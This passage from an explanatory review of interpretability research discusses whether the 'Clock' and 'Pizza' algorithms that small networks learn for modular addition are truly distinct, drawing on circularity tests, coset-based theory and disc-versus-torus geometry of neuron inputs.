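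Knowing what a design can compute is also not enough to predict which algorithm it will learn. In a variant of Model α, each input had its own embedding table, but the network still added the two vectors. With 256 dimensions, it could store a and b in separate coordinates, so that their sum kept both intact and the network could compute anything that Model δ can. After training, it behaved like the original Model α. Training evidently favours some of the available solutions over others, and Zhong and colleagues also interpret the difference between α and δ as a sign of how much such built-in tendencies matter.

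### Networks without clear circles

All the main plots of the transition leave out networks whose embeddings are not circular. To find these, Zhong and colleagues took the first four principal components of the embeddings and calculated how much of each one consists of a wave of a single frequency:

circularity = average over the four components of max over k of (2 / (p Σ_j v_j²)) |Σ_j v_j e^(2πijk/p)|²

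Here v_j is the value of the component for the number j, and i is the imaginary unit. The expression inside the average is the share of a component's variation that lies at its strongest frequency. A network counted as circular if the average was at least 99.5%. Models A and B both score around 99.8%.

| Layers | Runs with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
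| 4 | 6.08% |

Every run in these figures reached 100% accuracy, including the excluded networks. Some of the excluded networks had embeddings that lay along a line. Others had embeddings that formed looping three-dimensional shapes similar to Lissajous curves, which arise from combining waves of different frequencies. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks to future work.

McCracken and colleagues say they have solved this puzzle. In a network trained on addition mod 91, plotting two components of frequency 35 against each other gave a circle, while plotting a component of frequency 35 against one of frequency 8 gave a Lissajous curve. The curve appeared because the plot combined one component from each of two ordinary circles. This explains the strange shapes but not why so many networks failed the circularity test. The test scores each component separately, so a pure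 wave passes whatever its neighbour's frequency is.

A network fails only if its principal components mix frequencies, but a little mixing is enough. Even if three components are perfect, the fourth can have at most 2% of its variation outside its main frequency. Components can mix frequencies even when the underlying circles are perfect, because principal component analysis cannot separate two circles of nearly equal size. Ding and colleagues, who found circles in networks with concatenated embeddings, describe principal components as a loose approximation to the circles that a Fourier transform reveals. Some of the excluded networks may therefore be ordinary Clocks or Pizzas. Others probably are not, since *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports trained networks whose embeddings form grids. However, those networks were less accurate on average than circular ones, while the excluded networks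 here made no errors.

The reported boundary between Pizza and Clock thus describes about a third of the successful one-layer networks and a much smaller share of the deeper ones. The excluded runs may not be a random sample, because non-circular embeddings appeared at low attention rates, where Pizzas are most common. The plots therefore cannot show how common each algorithm is among all trained networks. The filter probably did not create the shift, though. The plots become noisier when all one-layer runs are included, and Zhong and colleagues saw very similar results without the filter in the variants with an equals sign or separate embedding tables.

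## Are the Clock and the Pizza really different algorithms?

Zhong and colleagues sorted networks by their gradients and logits, and concluded that the two main groups run different algorithms. In 2025, overlapping groups of researchers disputed this in two papers. In May, McCracken and colleagues argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one general method. In December, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues went further and argued that the Clock does not arise in practice. Both papers passed peer review at major machine learning conferences, the first at NeurIPS 2025 and the second at ICLR 2026.

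### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The general method is a loose version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, if a modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor, a number's remainders for those factors identify it uniquely. For example, 91 = 7 × 13. The numbers below 91 that leave remainder 3 after division by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on in steps of 7. Those that leave remainder 10 after division by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on in steps of 13. Each list is a coset, and only 10 is on both. To add mod 91, one can therefore add mod 7 and mod 13 separately and pick the only number below 91 that fits both results.

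A circular embedding can represent such lists. At frequency 7, numbers mod 91 that are 13 apart fall on the same point, so the circle shows only the remainder mod 13. A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to use, but networks still learn circles for it. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a run of numbers that are neighbours on a circle. On Model A's circle of frequency 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, because 17 × 7 = 119 is one more than a multiple of 59, so 3, 10, 17 and 24 lie side by side. If the answer is 10, this circle also gives high scores to 3 and 17, but 10 has different neighbours on other circles, so only 10 scores high on all of them.

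In their account, the neurons that do this are of one type, which they call simple neurons. Before the ReLU clips it, a simple neuron's input is

cos(w_k a − s) + cos(w_k b − t)

and the neuron raises the logit of candidate c in proportion to cos(w_k c − s − t). The phases s and t are the angles of a and b to which it responds most strongly. The doubled phase that Yip and colleagues found in Pizza networks is the case s = t.

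To test the model, McCracken and colleagues replaced the inputs of first-layer neurons with fitted waves of this form. They tested networks with one to four layers across many learning rates and weight decays, with ten seeds each, and accuracy stayed at 100% for a large share of the settings. Such waves were also enough in the later layers of MLPs, but many neurons in the later layers of transformers also needed a wave in a + b, which a sum of separate waves in a and b cannot produce.

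They also estimated how many frequencies a network needs:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here n is the modulus and m is the number of frequencies, which is also the right answer's score. The lead that answer should have over every other candidate, as a fraction of its score, is δ, and ρ is the probability of achieving that lead with randomly drawn frequencies. For n = 59, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the bound is 3.33, so four frequencies should give at least an even chance that the right answer, with a score of 4, leads all others by more than 0.4. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n because each extra frequency rules out a roughly constant share of the remaining wrong answers. The derivation is a heuristic that assumes equally strong circles, but the number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically, for moduli up to several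 thousand, in constant-attention transformers, ordinary transformers and MLPs with trainable embeddings.

The one clear exception is MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learn roughly n/2 frequencies. Adding an embedding or a second layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

### Does the template fit both by construction?

McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons activate only on approximate cosets. Their appendix acknowledges that all sinusoidal functions satisfy the theorem. This is because a cosine wave is positive on one unbroken half of its circle, and any unbroken stretch of a circle counts as an approximate coset. The evidence therefore comes from the experiments showing that neurons follow such waves.

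Those experiments rule out networks that memorise their answers or need most of the available frequencies. But as Zhong and colleagues describe them, the Clock and the Pizza both place numbers on a few circles and add up the resulting scores. They differ in how they get from two points on one circle to a + b, and the template doesn't specify that step. McCracken and colleagues accept this. They compare their template to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and write that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features.

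The evidence that networks imitate the exact theorem is mixed. Networks trained mod 66 used frequencies that produce exact cosets more often than others, but MLPs trained mod 91 from 100,000 seeds used all frequencies about equally often. McCracken and colleagues call the first result strong evidence for the template, and the second strong evidence that networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli. Neither result tests the theory much if both a preference for exact cosets and the lack of one count in its favour.

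McCracken and colleagues also extend the template to other groups, conjecturing that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. They report that *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2024) found circuits built on exact cosets in networks trained to combine permutations. One such coset is the set of all reorderings that move the first object to third place. So far the link between permutations and modular addition is mostly a matter of definition, because a run of neighbours on a circle of 59 numbers is not a coset in the usual sense. McCracken and colleagues did not test the groups between these two extremes.

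Chughtai and colleagues had described the embedding as holding the entries of rotation matrices, which are sines and cosines and so lie between −1 and 1. In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues report that about 5% of the larger embedding weights fell outside this range when they trained with small batches. They suggest that embeddings hold scaled and shifted waves instead, so networks with different-looking weights can still share a structure. This account of the waves' size and phase does not explain why so many of Zhong and colleagues' networks failed the test for circular embeddings.

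### Discs and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examine the step that the template does not specify. They take all first-layer neurons that share a frequency and treat their inputs for one pair (a, b) as the coordinates of a point. They then ask what shape the points for all pairs form. For simple neurons, the shape depends on the phases.

If s = t in every neuron, each input is

(cos w_k a + cos w_k b) cos s + (sin w_k a + sin w_k b) sin s

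The two brackets are the coordinates of E_a + E_b. However many neurons there are, their inputs depend only on those two numbers, and the points form the Pizza's disc. If s and t vary independently, the inputs depend on all four coordinates of the two embeddings, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which one angle can represent a and the other b.

The theorem assumes that s and t have the same distribution, which is plausible because a + b = b + a. It also assumes that the neurons are simple, which rules out the Clock from the start. In the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it, the ReLU layer receives cos(w_k(a + b)), which no sum of separate waves in a and b can equal. The theorem therefore cannot show that networks avoid the Clock, and measurements are needed to find out whether they do.

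The most direct measurement comes from Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published Models A and B and examined one group of neurons in each, at frequency 17 in A and 21 in B. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc. A finished Clock would also need only two components, but its points would lie on a circle, with none near the centre. The disc in Model B is therefore good evidence that attention had not completed the addition of angles at frequency 21.

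They then trained networks of four designs and recorded the pair (a, b) at which each neuron was most active. The main text gives 703 networks in total, while the appendix gives 703 per design. When s = t, the peak lies where a = b. Networks that add the embeddings had nearly all their peaks there, both kinds of transformer had most of theirs close by, and networks that concatenate the embeddings had peaks everywhere. They compared the distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how easily two sets of samples can be told apart. It was between 0.018 and 0.034 for transformers with constant attention compared with those with ordinary attention, and between 0.26 and 0.29 for networks that add the embeddings compared with those that concatenate them.

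Counting the holes in the shapes gave the same grouping. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and a hollow interior. In the first layer, networks that add embeddings and both kinds of transformer mostly formed discs, while networks that concatenate embeddings formed tori. In later layers, all four designs converged towards a circle.

### What happens after the disc

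That later circle weakens the claim that the Clock does not occur. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examine the input to the ReLU layer, but Nanda and colleagues had attributed the multiplication to attention and the ReLU layer together. A disc before the ReLU layer is therefore compatible with a Clock that the layer completes. In the workshop abstract *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues are closer to this view. They write that "both architectures contain both motifs", with Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and the logits.

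Simple neurons can in fact produce either algorithm's logits. If a layer contains every combination of s and t, the neurons' average contribution to the logit of c is

average of ReLU[cos(w_k a − s) + cos(w_k b − t)] cos(w_k c − s − t) = (4/3π²) cos(w_k(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score, with no dependence on a − b. If s = t in every neuron, the average is instead

(2/3π) |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| cos(w_k(a + b − c))

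which is the Pizza's. A network with concatenated embeddings can therefore behave like a Clock although it has no attention and none of its neurons multiplies anything. The networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained fit this, since the concatenating ones had low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, as a Clock should.

They nevertheless place the disc and the torus in one family, because flattening a torus in the right direction gives the disc. But flattening discards information. Nearly opposite pairs stay apart on the torus but all crowd together at the centre of the disc, whatever their sum, and this weakness distinguishes the Pizza from the Clock.

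Ordinary attention puts a network between the two cases. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that ordinary attention acts as "a weak non-linear layer". In these networks, and only with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons carry a wave in a + b on top of the simple form. This extra term could matter for some pairs even if it accounts for little of the variance. On a circle of radius 1, a pair's midpoint is typically 0.71 from the centre, and a term with 1% of the variance would typically be 0.07 in size. That is negligible for most pairs, but the most nearly opposite pairs mod 59 have a midpoint only 0.03 from the centre.

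Something like this seems to happen in Model B. In Zhong and colleagues' circle isolation experiment, a network that used only the midpoint should have failed on nearly opposite pairs. Model A failed on them, but Model B did not, even though the deletion had also removed the doubled frequencies that could have compensated on those pairs.

The older measures point the same way. The discrepancy between constant and ordinary attention was 0.775 by gradient symmetricity and 0.208 by distance irrelevance. By gradient symmetricity, the discrepancy between adding and concatenating was 1.35. In their table, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label 0.775 a very strong difference, but in their text they describe the two kinds of transformer as very close under all metrics. A discrepancy of 0.775 means that the two sets of scores are fairly easy to tell apart, but it doesn't measure how far apart they are.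 Individual networks with ordinary attention were spread widely between the adding and concatenating extremes.

They also trained their models differently from Zhong and colleagues, using 90% of the pairs instead of 80% and far lower weight-decay settings. The learning rate differed by a factor of three between the two kinds of transformer, and the weight decay by a factor of 25, so attention was not the only thing that varied. None of this affects the analysis of Models A and B, which is the stronger part of their case.

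### Levels of sameness

Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as the same algorithm. The answer changes with the level of description:

| Level | What has to match | Clock and Pizza networks |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output behaviour | The predicted answers, or more strictly all the logits | Same answers, but the logits can depend differently on a − b |
| Abstract algorithm | The overall plan of using several circles and adding their scores | Same, as McCracken and colleagues argue |
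| Procedure on one circle | How the network gets from two points to a + b | Different at the extremes, as Zhong and colleagues argue, with a range in between |
| Intermediate geometry | The shape formed by the neurons' inputs | Nearly the same for both kinds of transformer, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found, but different with concatenated embeddings |
| Weights | The frequencies and the individual neurons | Different, even between seeds of one design |

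The best-supported reading is that the Clock and the Pizza are forms of one construction, in which the phases and any extra products from attention determine how much the output depends on a − b. The original claim of two algorithms is therefore too strong if it means that the mechanisms are unrelated, or that ordinary attention completes the Clock by itself. Calling them a single algorithm would also go too far if it implied that networks all treat nearly opposite pairs the same way.

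Not all researchers have accepted the unification. In November 2026, Sager and colleagues still cited the Pizza as a different algorithm. They use "circuit" only for the way neurons carry out an algorithm. By changing only how training distributes the learning signal, they spread the same periodic computation over the equivalent of 254 of a layer's 256 neurons instead of 154. They count the two versions as different circuits for the same algorithm.

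Similar internal geometry in one pair of networks is also limited evidence that they share an algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose comparing sets of networks that implement each candidate algorithm. They built 600 transformers that detect whether a list is a permutation, 100 for each of six known procedures. Their measure equals 1 when the internal representations do not distinguish two procedures. The four procedures based on sorting averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the two based on counting. Here too, procedures could be partly similar, and under the paper's definition, whether two count as the same depends on the chosen level of abstraction.

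Language models retrained with different random seeds also match in some ways but not others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) found that attention heads that attend to the preceding token emerged at a similar point in training across seeds, but in different positions. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) matched heads between retrained copies of small models. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer in a task about who receives an object. Models that differed only in their seed needed two or three heads, but that count depends on a cut-off, and in one model it went from two to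 three and back late in training.
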